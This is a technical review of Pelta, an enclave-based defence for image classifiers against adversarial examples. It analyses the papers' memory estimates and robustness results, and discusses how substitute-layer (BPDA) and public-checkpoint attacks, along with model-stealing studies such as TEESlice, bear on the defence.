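Big Transfer (BiT) models are very large convolutional networks. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. BiT first applies weight standardisation, which rescales the weights in each filter to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Pelta shields the first weight-standardised convolution and the operation after it. In their first paper, Queyrut and colleagues say this operation is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the second, they say it is padding, which adds a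 border of zeros.

In ResNet-56 and ResNet-164, which are smaller convolutional networks, the shield covers the first convolution, the batch normalisation that rescales its output, and the ReLU that follows.

Queyrut and colleagues explain that each shield contains either two learned operations or one that the attacker cannot invert, so that the attacker cannot recover the hidden values with certainty. This reasoning is weak for BiT if the shield ends with padding, because anyone can strip off a border of zeros. That leaves weight standardisation as the step the attacker cannot invert, since many sets of raw weights give the same standardised filters. But the input gradient depends only on the standardised filters, so the attacker does not need the raw weights to compute it.

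The shields also hide very different numbers of weights. The first convolution of a standard CIFAR ResNet has 16 filters with 27 weights each, or 432 weights. In BiT-M-R101x3, which is three times as wide as an ordinary ResNet, the first convolution has 192 filters with 147 weights each, or 28,224. The matrix E in ViT-L/16 has 786,432. Convolutional networks were also less robust than transformers in the second paper's tests, and Queyrut and colleagues suggest putting more of their layers in the enclave.

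### Counting the shielded parameters

ViT-L/16 turns each patch into a vector with 1,024 entries. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the shielded part has these parameters:

| Shielded part of ViT-L/16 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Patch embedding matrix E (768 × 1,024) | 786,432 |
| Constants added after the multiplication | 1,024 |
| Class token | 1,024 |
| Position embedding (197 × 1,024) | 201,728 |
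| Total | 990,208 |

The model has about 304 million parameters, about 302 million of them in its 24 blocks. The shield covers about 0.33% of the model's parameters, or 0.34% using the slightly lower total of 292 million that Qi and colleagues give. Stored as four-byte single-precision numbers, the shielded parameters take up just under 4 MB.

Extending the shield by one block would take far more memory. A block of ViT-L/16 has about 12.6 million parameters, which take up 50 MB, more than the 30 MB limit that Queyrut and colleagues cite for TrustZone. A block of the smaller ViT-B/16 takes up about 28 MB, so it would not fit alongside the front end. To shield more of the model, a defender would have to shield only part of a block or store the weights with fewer bits, which Mo and colleagues suggest as one option for small enclaves.

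### Two memory estimates that disagree

Each of the Pelta papers estimates how much enclave memory the shield needs and what portion of the model it covers.

| Model | First paper: memory | First paper: portion shielded | Second paper: memory | Second paper: portion shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 12.01 MB | 0.350% | 15.16 MB | 1.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 11.97 MB | 3.61% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 16.95 MB | 0.004% | 65.20 KB | 0.0045% |
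| BiT-M-R152x4 | – | – | 322.14 KB | 0.00923% |

From the first paper to the second, the memory for ViT-L/16 rises by a quarter and the portion nearly quadruples. The memory for BiT-M-R101x3 falls by a factor of 260, while the portion hardly changes. The difference in datasets cannot explain the drop for BiT, because the second paper gives its figures for the ImageNet versions of the models, and ImageNet pictures are larger than the CIFAR-10 pictures used in the first paper's experiments. Both papers say they assume the worst case, in which the enclave keeps all its activations and gradients until the end of the pass.

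The second paper's figures for the transformers are easy to reproduce. Queyrut and colleagues say they added up every shielded weight, activation and gradient in single precision. For ViT-L/16, the activations come to 905,216 values if the count includes the image, the same pixels cut into patches, the projected patches, the sequence with the class token, and the sequence with positions added. Adding the 990,208 parameters gives 1,895,424 values. Storing a gradient for each value doubles the number, and at four bytes each the total is 15.16 MB. The same count gives 11.97 MB for ViT-B/16, and both totals match the paper's table.

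The second paper's percentages look like shares of memory. Dividing 15.16 MB by 1.34% gives 1.13 GB, and dividing 11.97 MB by 3.61% gives 332 MB, which is close to the size of the two models' weights, about 1.2 GB and 346 MB. The percentages cannot be shares of the parameters, because 1.34% of 304 million is about 4 million, four times the number in the shield. If they are shares of memory, the two totals behind each percentage are not comparable, because the enclave's total includes activations and gradients while the model's seems to cover only weights.

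This reading does not work for the first paper, where the same division gives a model size of 3.4 GB for ViT-L/16 and an absurd 424 GB for BiT. The first paper probably counted parameters, since its 0.350% for ViT-L/16 is close to the true parameter share. Comparing the two percentages directly would wrongly suggest that the later shield covers four times as much of the model.

The second paper's memory figures for BiT can't be right under its own counting rule. A 224 × 224 colour image takes 602 KB in single precision, more than nine times the 65.20 KB the table lists for the whole BiT-M-R101x3 shield. The first convolution also produces 192 channels of 112 × 112 values, which take 9.6 MB. Counting the image, the filters, this output and a gradient for each gives about 21 MB, so the first paper's figure of 16.95 MB is at least the right order of magnitude.

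The error matters for the pair of models that Queyrut and colleagues defend together, a ViT and a BiT. The first paper puts the pair at 28.96 MB, just inside the 30 MB limit. The second puts it at under 16 MB, but with BiT at 21 MB the pair would need about 36 MB. The pair would then fit only if the enclave cleared one model's values before running the other.

ViT-L/16 alone can also exceed the limit. The 15.16 MB figure is for a single image, and each further image in a training batch adds 7.2 MB if the enclave keeps them all, so a batch of four needs about 37 MB. The device can avoid this by processing the images one at a time and summing the weight gradients. Larger images are harder to accommodate because they have more patches and need a longer position table. At 384 × 384 pixels, a common size for fine-tuning vision transformers, one image needs up to 32 MB.

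Some enclaves are also much smaller than 30 MB. The development board that Mo and colleagues used gave applications 14 MiB (about 14.7 MB) of secure memory, which is slightly too little for ViT-L/16 in the worst case. Without gradients, the same shield needs 7.6 MB and would fit. A careful implementation could use even less memory by embedding one patch at a time and overwriting the intermediate values. The enclave would then hold little more than 4 MB of parameters and 0.8 MB of output.

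## Measured robustness when the attacker guesses the hidden layers

An attacker who does not have the Jacobian of the shielded layers can still guess it and multiply the boundary gradient by the guess. Queyrut and colleagues tested their shields against one such guess, a layer filled with random numbers.

### Models and attacks

The attacks targeted seven image classifiers. Three are vision transformers: ViT-L/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The other four are convolutional: ResNet-56, ResNet-164 and two BiT models. Six were tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and four on ImageNet.

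For each dataset, Queyrut and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the models classified correctly. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% before any attack, and the reported figures are higher than they would be on a full test set. For example, a shielded ResNet-56 still classified 60.8% of the selected CIFAR-100 images correctly under the strongest attack. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images is 70.0%, so under the same attack it would classify about 43% of the full test set correctly.

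Four of the five attacks on single models had a fixed pixel limit of 0.031 on the two CIFAR datasets, which is about 8/255, and twice that on ImageNet. Two of them were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps. The others work as follows:

- The momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps a running total of the gradients from all steps so far and moves each pixel value by the sign of that total. One misleading gradient is then less likely to reverse the direction.
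- Auto projected gradient descent (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and can restart from the best point it has found. It had a budget of 5,000 queries.

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change to the input and one for how far the model still is from a wrong answer. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the change.

### A random layer in place of the shielded ones

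All five attacks need an input gradient. The attacker in these tests produces a substitute by passing the boundary gradient δ through a transposed convolution with random, untrained weights.

A transposed convolution works in the opposite direction to an ordinary one. It multiplies each value of δ by every weight in a small grid, spreads the products over a window of pixels, and adds them up where windows overlap. Back-propagation through a convolution does the same, using the convolution's own filters as the weights. For a hidden layer that is a plain convolution, the attacker therefore performs the same calculation as back-propagation, but with the wrong weights.

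The same is nearly true for a vision transformer, because the patch embedding is equivalent to a convolution whose windows don't overlap. If the random layer had E as its weights, it would return the exact gradient.

Queyrut and colleagues describe this upsampling as a last resort and note that it may never find an adversarial image.

### Single models

Each cell gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the shield and then with it.

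| Attack | ViT-L/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.2% → 99.3% | 38.6% → 91.2% | 33.5% → 92.8% | 23.9% → 75.6% | 30.0% → 78.7% | 84.8% → 90.9% |
| PGD | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 96.2% | 2.1% → 98.0% | 0.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 82.7% | 0.0% → 74.1% |
| MIM | 6.2% → 98.7% | 0.3% → 97.3% | 3.3% → 97.9% | 0.0% → 95.9% | 0.0% → 96.3% | 0.0% → 83.1% |
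| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% → 99.1% | 0.0% → 95.8% | 0.0% → 96.9% | 0.0% → 95.2% | 0.0% → 96.0% | 0.0% → 98.0% |
| APGD | 0.0% → 90.6% | 0.0% → 88.9% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.0% → 57.1% | 0.0% → 60.0% | 0.0% → 57.3% |

PGD, Carlini–Wagner and APGD fool nearly every model on nearly every image when there is no shield. With the shield, the transformers still classify at least 88.9% of images correctly under each of these attacks.

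Some of the shielded results look odd, though. PGD's many small steps help an attacker who has the exact gradient, and PGD always beat FGSM in the unshielded tests. With the shield on, FGSM did better than PGD against four of the six models. It fooled ViT-B/16 on 88 of the 1,000 images, while PGD fooled it on only 38.

The step sizes probably explain the reversal. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full limit of 0.031 in one step. Each of PGD's 20 steps is one twentieth of that limit, so a value reaches it only if all 20 steps push in the same direction. If the guessed signs flipped at random between steps, a value would typically end up about a fifth of the way to the limit (1/√20 ≈ 0.22). PGD may therefore have changed the images much less than the limit allowed. An attacker could fix this by taking larger steps.

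The gap between PGD and MIM on the ResNets is harder to explain. Momentum should make the steps more consistent, yet ResNet-56 still classified 95.9% of its images correctly under MIM, compared with 81.3% under PGD. Queyrut and colleagues don't report how many steps they used for MIM, and a shorter run could explain the difference.

APGD was the most effective attack on every shielded model. Against ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10, it fooled the model on 94 images, compared with 8 for PGD. Part of its advantage may come from checking the loss rather than from the gradient. The attacker can still run the model on any image and see the loss, so APGD can discard moves that lowered the loss and continue from the best image so far. With enough attempts, it can make progress this way even when its guesses are poor.

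The next table gives robust accuracy under APGD with the shield on. Without the shield, every figure in it would be 0.0%.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.6% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.9% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 89.9% | 89.0% | – |
| ResNet-56 | 57.1% | 60.8% | – |
| ResNet-164 | 60.0% | 62.1% | – |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 57.3% | 59.8% | 73.4% |
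| BiT-M-R152x4 | – | – | 67.1% |

Queyrut and colleagues write that larger models are generally more robust behind the shield. The APGD results offer little support for this claim. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for figures near 90% and 3 points for those near 60%. ViT-L/16 scores less than 2 points higher than ViT-B/16 on the CIFAR datasets and lower on ImageNet, where the larger BiT also scores lower than the smaller one. The difference between transformers and convolutional networks is far too large to be due to chance.

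### Why convolutional networks do worse

Queyrut and colleagues attribute the weaker protection partly to transformers being more robust in general, and partly to differences in the boundary gradient between the kinds of network.

The first layer of a convolutional network preserves the image's spatial layout. For a CIFAR image, the boundary gradient of ResNet-56 consists of 16 grids of 32 × 32 values, and each position in a grid corresponds to a position in the image. The attacker can therefore see which parts of the image matter most to the loss. It has to guess only the 432 weights that combine the 16 grids, over a few neighbouring positions, into a gradient for each colour. Since the network uses the same weights at every position, a lucky guess helps across the whole image.

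In ViT-L/16, the attacker knows which patch each row of the boundary gradient belongs to, but the numbers within a row don't correspond to the patch's individual pixels. To turn a row into pixel gradients, the attacker has to guess all 786,432 weights in the patch embedding matrix E.

The number of hidden weights can't be the whole explanation. BiT-M-R101x3 hides 28,224 weights in its first convolution, 65 times as many as ResNet-56, and still did worse under PGD and no better under APGD. Spatial layout fits this result better, because BiT's boundary gradient also has a spatial layout.

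Queyrut and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit the layout through average upsampling, which would spread each boundary value evenly over the pixels it came from. This needs no training or knowledge of the hidden weights, but they did not test it. The results for convolutional networks may therefore be too favourable to the defence, even against an attacker with no more information than the one they tested.

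### An attack on two models at once

Images that fool a transformer often fail to fool a convolutional network, and vice versa. A defender can exploit this by running one of each and picking one at random to classify each image. The first Pelta paper, by Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, tested such an ensemble of ViT-L/16 and BiT-M-R101x3 on CIFAR-10. The second paper added CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a larger BiT model for ImageNet.

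The attack in both papers is the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which tries to fool both models with the same image. At each step it moves the image by the sign of a blended gradient:

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(G(xᵗ))

G = λ · ∇ₓL_B + (1 − λ) · φ ⊙ ∇ₓL_V

Here α is the step size, L_B is BiT's loss, L_V is the transformer's loss, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attacker sets λ by hand to balance the two models. The factor φ gives more weight to the parts of the image that the transformer attends to:

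φ = [ Π over blocks ( Σ over heads (0.5 · W + 0.5 · I) ) ] ⊙ x

Each of the 24 blocks in ViT-L/16 has 16 attention heads, which run self-attention in parallel. W is one head's table of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying across the blocks estimates how much each patch influences the final output. The formula leaves out the step that stretches these patch weights over the pixels. Pelta leaves all 24 blocks outside the enclave, so the attacker can still compute φ exactly and lacks only the gradients.

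On CIFAR-10, λ was 0.0002 and the attack took ten steps of 0.0031. Even with such a small λ, the attack worked against both models when they had no shield, leaving BiT correct on only 25.2% of its images and the transformer on 28.1%. λ presumably compensates for a large difference in size between the two models' gradients.

The table gives robust accuracy for each way of applying the shield. The last column shows accuracy when random noise within the pixel limit replaces the attack.

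| Dataset and model | No shield | Only ViT shielded | Only BiT shielded | Both shielded | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 28.1% | 99.2% | 14.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 25.2% | 0.3% | 78.9% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 27.2% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 5.2% | 99.6% | 4.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BiT | 18.3% | 0.2% | 50.0% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
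| CIFAR-100, ensemble | 12.2% | 49.5% | 27.5% | 90.8% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 6.3% | 99.2% | 6.1% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, BiT | 15.2% | 0.6% | 45.5% | 76.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 10.8% | 49.9% | 25.8% | 87.0% | 100.0% |

With both models shielded, the attack does no better than random noise on CIFAR-10. It does considerably better than noise on the other two datasets, where nearly all of the gain comes from BiT's errors. On ImageNet, BiT correctly classifies every image with random noise but only 76.2% of the attacked ones.

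Shielding one model makes the other easier to fool. With only the transformer shielded on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy rises to 99.2%, while BiT's falls from 25.2% to 0.3%. The attack no longer has to compromise between two useful gradients, so it follows BiT's. The ensemble picks each model half the time, which gives

(99.2% + 0.3%) / 2 = 49.75%

The measured figure is 49.7%. The ensemble cannot do better than about 50% while one of its members fails on nearly every image.

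Even that 50% depends on the victim classifying the image only once. If a device classifies the same attacked image five times and picks a model at random each time, it has a 1 in 32 chance of using the transformer all five times. Otherwise it uses BiT at least once and almost certainly gets a wrong label from it. A defender who can shield only one of the two models would do better to run that model alone.

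When only BiT was shielded, it kept 78.9% of its CIFAR-10 images, against 98.8% under random noise. Much of this damage may have come from the transformer's gradient, which the attacker had in exact form. Queyrut and colleagues observe that BiT is sensitive to images crafted against the transformer, and when both models were shielded, BiT kept 98.5% even though the attacker used the same kind of upsampling on it. They take the gap between 78.9% and 98.8% as a sign that upsampling recovers useful information from BiT's boundary gradient. The single-model tests are better evidence for this, because PGD brought a shielded BiT down to 74.1% when there was no second model.

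Both papers report the same CIFAR-10 figures for the attacked ensemble, from no shield to full shield. The second paper extends the first experiment but does not repeat it independently.

### Limits of the tests

Simulating the enclave is not a serious problem for these measurements, because an attacker who cannot read a value is in the same position whether hardware or a Python program hides it. This assumes that a real enclave would keep the value secret. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber released code only for the CIFAR-10 ensemble under SAGA, so anyone who wants to check the single-model results has to rebuild those tests.

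Queyrut and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over ten attacks, which measures how well a typical attempt does. But a persistent attacker can generate as many random layers as it likes, run the model on each resulting image, and keep any that works, so it needs only one successful attempt per original image. Under APGD, one attempt fooled a shielded ResNet-56 on 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images. If five attempts had independent chances on each image, they would together fool about 94%. Real attempts would overlap because some images are easier to attack than others, so the true figure for five attempts would lie between 42.9% and 94%.

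The attacker did not train a substitute for the hidden layers or start from public embedding weights. Queyrut and colleagues leave both to future work, and they did not run a black-box attack either. Their figures therefore measure how badly a random guess performs, and a high robustness score is mathematically expected when the attacker has to guess hundreds of thousands of weights.

Designers of other enclave partitions now assume a better-informed attacker. In the threat model of Sun and colleagues, the attacker knows the protection strategy, can infer the architecture, and can query the model on a number of inputs equal to at most 1% of the training set. *MirageNet* (2026), which splits a model between an enclave and a graphics processor, assumes that the attacker also knows the model's public pre-trained counterparts and may hold up to 10% of the training data, which it can use to train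 a copy. Both designs are meant to prevent theft of the model or its training data, so their results cannot be compared with Pelta's. However, the attacker they describe is closer to a real federated client, which has its own training data and often knows which public checkpoint the model came from.

The high scores also cannot be compared fairly with those for adversarial training, because the two defences faced different attackers. Kim and colleagues' pFedDef still classified 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when another client attacked using exact gradients from that client's own model. Pelta's attackers had no exact input gradient for any shielded model.

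All the tests used small changes spread over whole digital images. In their article for the LexTech Institute, Schiavoni and Queyrut apply the results to road signs and write that the attacker's patches would not cause a misclassification. A patch attack changes a few pixels by a large amount and has to work at different distances and in different lighting. Neither paper reports a test of one. The papers also state that Pelta applies directly to language and audio models, but report no test of this.

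### Evidence since 2023

There appears to be no independent replication of these results, and no published test of Pelta against a stronger attacker. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a recent review, examined 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences for models that run on phones and other small devices. Six of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, which include evasion, but the review found that none of the 44 defence papers explicitly addressed them.

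This finding does not take Pelta into account. Tsiatsikas and colleagues do not cite Pelta, which reflects the scope of their review rather than a judgement on Pelta's quality. They excluded papers on federated learning training, and their search required a phrase such as "on-device inference", "edge inference" or "TinyML" in the title, abstract or keywords. The titles and abstracts of the two Pelta papers contain none of these.

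The review contains evidence for Pelta's premise that access to gradients matters. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a 2024 tool that converts compiled phone models back into a form from which an attacker can compute gradients. It worked on 92.6% of 244 real models. PGD then succeeded in 89.03% of attempts, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. Denying an attacker gradients can therefore make attacks much less successful, provided the attacker has no good way to reconstruct them.

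## Replacing the hidden layers with trained or public ones

A random layer is about the worst substitute an attacker could use. A more capable attacker would train a layer to behave like the hidden one, or take a similar layer from a public checkpoint. The technique of attacking with such a substitute dates from 2018, five years before Pelta, and its inventors used it to break defences that hid gradients.

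### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and called it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose one layer f of a network has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function g that gives nearly the same outputs, so that g(x) ≈ f(x). At each attack step it runs the image through the real network, including f, and back-propagates from the loss as usual. When it reaches f, it uses the derivative of g instead. Against a shielded model, a PGD step becomes

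xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(Ĵᵀ · δ) )

where Ĵ is the Jacobian of the substitute layer and δ is the boundary gradient.

The attacker uses the substitute g only in the backward pass. If g were also used in the forward pass, the loss and δ would belong to a slightly different network, and an image that fools that network may not fool the real one. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both directions against two defences, the attack failed completely against one and was many times less effective against the other. Pelta's enclave runs the real layers on any image the client supplies, so the attacker always has a correct forward pass.

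The simplest substitute is the identity function, g(x) = x. It suits defences that clean up an image before classifying it, because the cleaned image looks much like the original. Using it takes almost no effort, because *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a public toolbox of attacks, includes a wrapper that swaps in any chosen backward pass.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. BPDA and two related techniques broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

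One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps in the encoding with ramps for the backward pass. The defence's designers had measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a pixel limit of 0.031, and the new attack cut this to 0%. The robust accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones, fell from 46% to 9%. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN, a similar scheme.

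These results do not transfer directly to Pelta, because the attackers in 2018 knew what each layer did but could not differentiate it. Pelta's hidden layers are easy to differentiate, but the attacker doesn't know their weights and has to find g first. Queyrut and colleagues describe their random upsampling as a form of BPDA. It replaces the backward pass, but a random layer does not approximate the hidden one, so their tests do not meet the condition that makes BPDA work.

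### Testing a defence with attacks designed for it

By 2020, most designers of defences knew they had to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues used only known tools to reduce the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

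The Pelta tests have the same weakness. The attacker uses one kind of random layer for both transformers and convolutional networks, although the hidden operations differ between the two and the attacker knows what they are. An adaptive attacker would at least use a substitute with the same structure as the hidden layers and fit it to whatever they can observe.

A single-step attack beat an iterative one on four of the six shielded CIFAR-10 models, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of a defence that merely obstructs the attacker's search. PGD's small steps may explain this result, but then the attack needed better settings before its failure could count as evidence of robustness.

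Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of a defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack does not prepare the model for a strong one. The planned combination of Pelta with adversarial training could have the same problem if clients generated their training examples with a poor substitute layer instead of having the enclave compute the exact gradient.

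### How close the substitute has to be

For a vision transformer, the attacker needs an estimate of the patch embedding matrix E. Write the estimate as Ê = E + D, where D is the error. The attacker's gradient for patch i is then

δᵢÊᵀ = δᵢEᵀ + δᵢDᵀ

The first term is the true gradient and the second is the error. Suppose that the error is r times as long as the true gradient and unrelated to it in direction. The cosine of the angle between the attacker's gradient and the true one is then

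cos θ = 1 / √(1 + r²)

If the gradient's entries are also normally distributed, the fraction of wrong signs is arctan(r)/π. The increase in loss from a sign step, divided by the largest possible first-order increase, equals the cosine.

| Relative error r | Cosine | Correct signs | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 85% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 71% |
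| 3 | 0.32 | 60% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 53% | 10% |

A substitute can therefore be useful even if it is quite inaccurate. When the error is as large as the gradient, the attacker keeps 71% of the gain per step, far more than random signs would give. The attacker can also take more steps, which is how Athalye and colleagues made up for their approximate gradients.

The substitute's accuracy still matters, because a crude one can fail. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes a test on a network that resamples each image roughly as the retina does. PGD with the true gradient always did better than BPDA with the identity function as the substitute, although BPDA succeeded when very large changes were allowed. The test covered only two images.

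### An attacker who knows only the architecture

Knowing the architecture tells the attacker that the first layer multiplies each patch by a matrix of a certain size. This attacker has no images from the task and no public weights, but it can feed random noise to the enclave and record the boundary activations that come out. It then trains Ê to reproduce them by minimising

½ · average of ‖xÊ − xE‖²

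over the patches x. (The position embedding adds a constant at each position, which the attacker can learn at the same time.)

How fast Ê approaches E depends on the training images. If patterns of pixels vary independently across the patches and average zero, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error for a pattern with variance λ by 1 − ηλ. In noise, all patterns have the same variance, so the attacker can choose an η that removes every pattern's error quickly. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so smooth patterns vary much more than fine textures. If η is 1/λ for the strongest pattern and a texture has a thousandth of that pattern's variance, 37% of the texture's error remains after 1,000 steps. An evasion attack can use fine textures as freely as smooth patterns, so noise is better training material here than photographs.

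With enough noise images, rounding in the enclave's output is the main limit on the accuracy of Ê, and the gradient becomes nearly exact. The attacker could also solve for E directly from the same outputs. The convolutional networks are harder because their shields include nonlinear steps, but the attacker knows these steps too and can build them into the substitute.

The computation is small because the patch embedding accounts for under 1% of the multiplications in a ViT-B/16 forward pass. The attacker needs the full network only during the attack, to compute δ.

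### An attacker with data from the task

If the enclave's output is too noisy or restricted to train on, a client can use its own labelled images instead. It copies the clear layers, puts an untrained layer in front of them and trains only that layer until the network gives the right labels.

This attacker needs more data and gets a less accurate gradient. Labels constrain the new layer only through the final answer, so many different matrices can classify the same images correctly. Training also barely constrains how the layer handles patterns that rarely occur in the images. However, the clear layers work well only on vectors like those they were trained on, which pushes the new layer towards the hidden one for ordinary image content.

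A client could also train every layer of its substitute, which would make the client an ordinary transfer attacker. In experiments by Li, Gao and Wang, public ImageNet weights and varied training images made such attackers much stronger. Those attackers could not read any of the victim's layers, whereas Pelta's attacker can read all but the first few.

### An attacker with the public checkpoint

The third attacker trains nothing. It downloads the public checkpoint from which the model started and uses that checkpoint's patch embedding as Ê. Public checkpoints matter in the setting that Queyrut and colleagues describe, where a server sends an expensive model to clients to fine-tune on their own data.

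In the two-value example from earlier, the hidden matrix was [[2, −1], [1, 3]], and with δ = (1, −0.5) the true gradient was (1.5, −2.5). If the public version is [[1.8, −0.9], [1.1, 2.7]], which differs from the hidden matrix by 10% of its length, the attacker computes a gradient of (1.25, −2.25). Both signs are correct, so a sign step still raises the loss by the full 4ε.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the first layer unchanged. LoRA, a popular one, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to selected layers. If the operator adds them only to the transformer blocks, the patch embedding keeps its public values. The enclave then protects a matrix that anyone can download, so the third attacker can compute the input gradient exactly.

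When fine-tuning does change the embedding, the result depends on how much it changes, which neither Pelta paper measures. The attacker can estimate this because it can read every clear layer. It can compare those weights with the candidate checkpoints online, identify the right one and see how much the clear layers have changed. If the blocks have barely changed, the embedding probably hasn't changed much either, though the operator may have used a different learning rate for the first layer.

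Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect evidence on this movement in *No Privacy Left Outside*. They attacked ShadowNet, which runs convolutional layers outside the enclave but disguises their filters by adding random masks and shuffling their order. Several filters share a mask, so subtracting one filter from another can cancel it. After removing the masks, they assigned each recovered filter the position of the nearest filter in the same layer of the public model. This position was correct for more than 95% of the filters.

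Most filters therefore still carried a clear trace of the public weights after fine-tuning, even though the victim models had trained for 100 passes over their data. The filters may still have moved a long way, because in a space with many dimensions a filter can do so and remain closer to its own starting point than to any other filter. The experiment used convolutional networks, not transformers.

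### Stealing partitioned networks

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of partition, including ShadowNet's. In the other four, the enclave held the last layer, the first four layers, the 1% of weights with the largest values, or a random 20% of layers. The partition with the first four layers comes from the Serdab system and is the closest to Pelta.

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study works out the victim model's architecture, takes a public checkpoint of the same design and copies the victim's readable layers into it. The attacker then queries the victim for labels on some images and trains the combined model on the labelled images. The study limited these queries to less than 1% of the training set's size, or under 500 images for CIFAR-10. In a federation that split CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, each client would hold 500 images of its own.

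The table shows how accurately the stolen copy classified test images. TEESlice is Zhang and colleagues' own defence.

| Victim and dataset | Nothing shielded | First four layers shielded | Whole model shielded | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 63.6% | 24.4% | 19.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% | 46.5% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 93.9% | 19.9% | 31.4% |
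| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 78.0% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 14.6% | 30.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 72.2% | 10.9% | 9.8% |

For ResNet18 and VGG16, shielding the first four layers lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by less than 4 percentage points. The attack worked because it combined public early layers with the victim's own later layers. When the whole victim was shielded, the attacker also started from a public model, but the copies were poor. A marked exception among the additional networks was ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, where shielding the first four layers cut the copy's accuracy from 91% to about 31%.

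Zhang and colleagues then enlarged each shield until the model was no easier to steal than if all of it were in the enclave. Shields that start at the first layer had to cover the entire network in 11 of 12 cases. On average, the enclave had to do 95% of the computation, which would defeat the purpose of a partition.

These experiments mainly measured model stealing and membership inference, so they don't give a success rate for evasion attacks on Pelta. An accurate copy can have a different input gradient from the original. However, Zhang and colleagues also computed adversarial images on the stolen copies, using seven PGD steps and a pixel limit of 0.03, and tried them on the victims. They report that the results agree with their main findings, which suggests that the attacks often transferred when the copies were accurate.

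An evasion attacker facing Pelta has an easier task than Zhang's attacker, which trained on labels alone. The evasion attacker sees the boundary activations and can run the victim's real layers forwards, so it needs the substitute only for the last step of back-propagation. However, the victims in these experiments were all convolutional image classifiers, and Pelta gave its strongest results with transformers.

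### Training the secret part separately

According to Zhang and colleagues, all five partitions are weak because the owner fine-tunes the whole model on private data before deciding which part to hide. By then, every layer has absorbed some private information, including the layers that run outside the enclave.

TEESlice separates the private layers from the public ones before training on private data, rather than after. It keeps a public model (the backbone) unchanged and adds small private layers (slices) that connect nearby backbone layers. Only the slices learn from private data. Each slice has a learned scalar that controls its influence, and training repeatedly removes the slices with the smallest scalars as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices run in the enclave with the backbone's nonlinear operations, while a graphics processor handles the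 backbone's linear layers.

The values that pass between the two would reveal a lot, so the enclave encrypts them. It adds a random mask m to the values h, and the graphics processor computes the linear layer g on the sum. Because g is linear, the enclave can recover the answer by subtraction:

g(h + m) − g(m) = g(h)

The enclave works with whole numbers modulo a large prime and uses each mask only once. It can compute g(m) in advance.

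On average, copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, compared with 4.03 times for the four-layer shield. The results varied, and the table shows that the copy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 was about twice as accurate as with full shielding. Membership inference did no better than guessing. The enclave performed about 5% of the computation on average, and the relative loss of accuracy averaged 0.34% for networks other than AlexNet.

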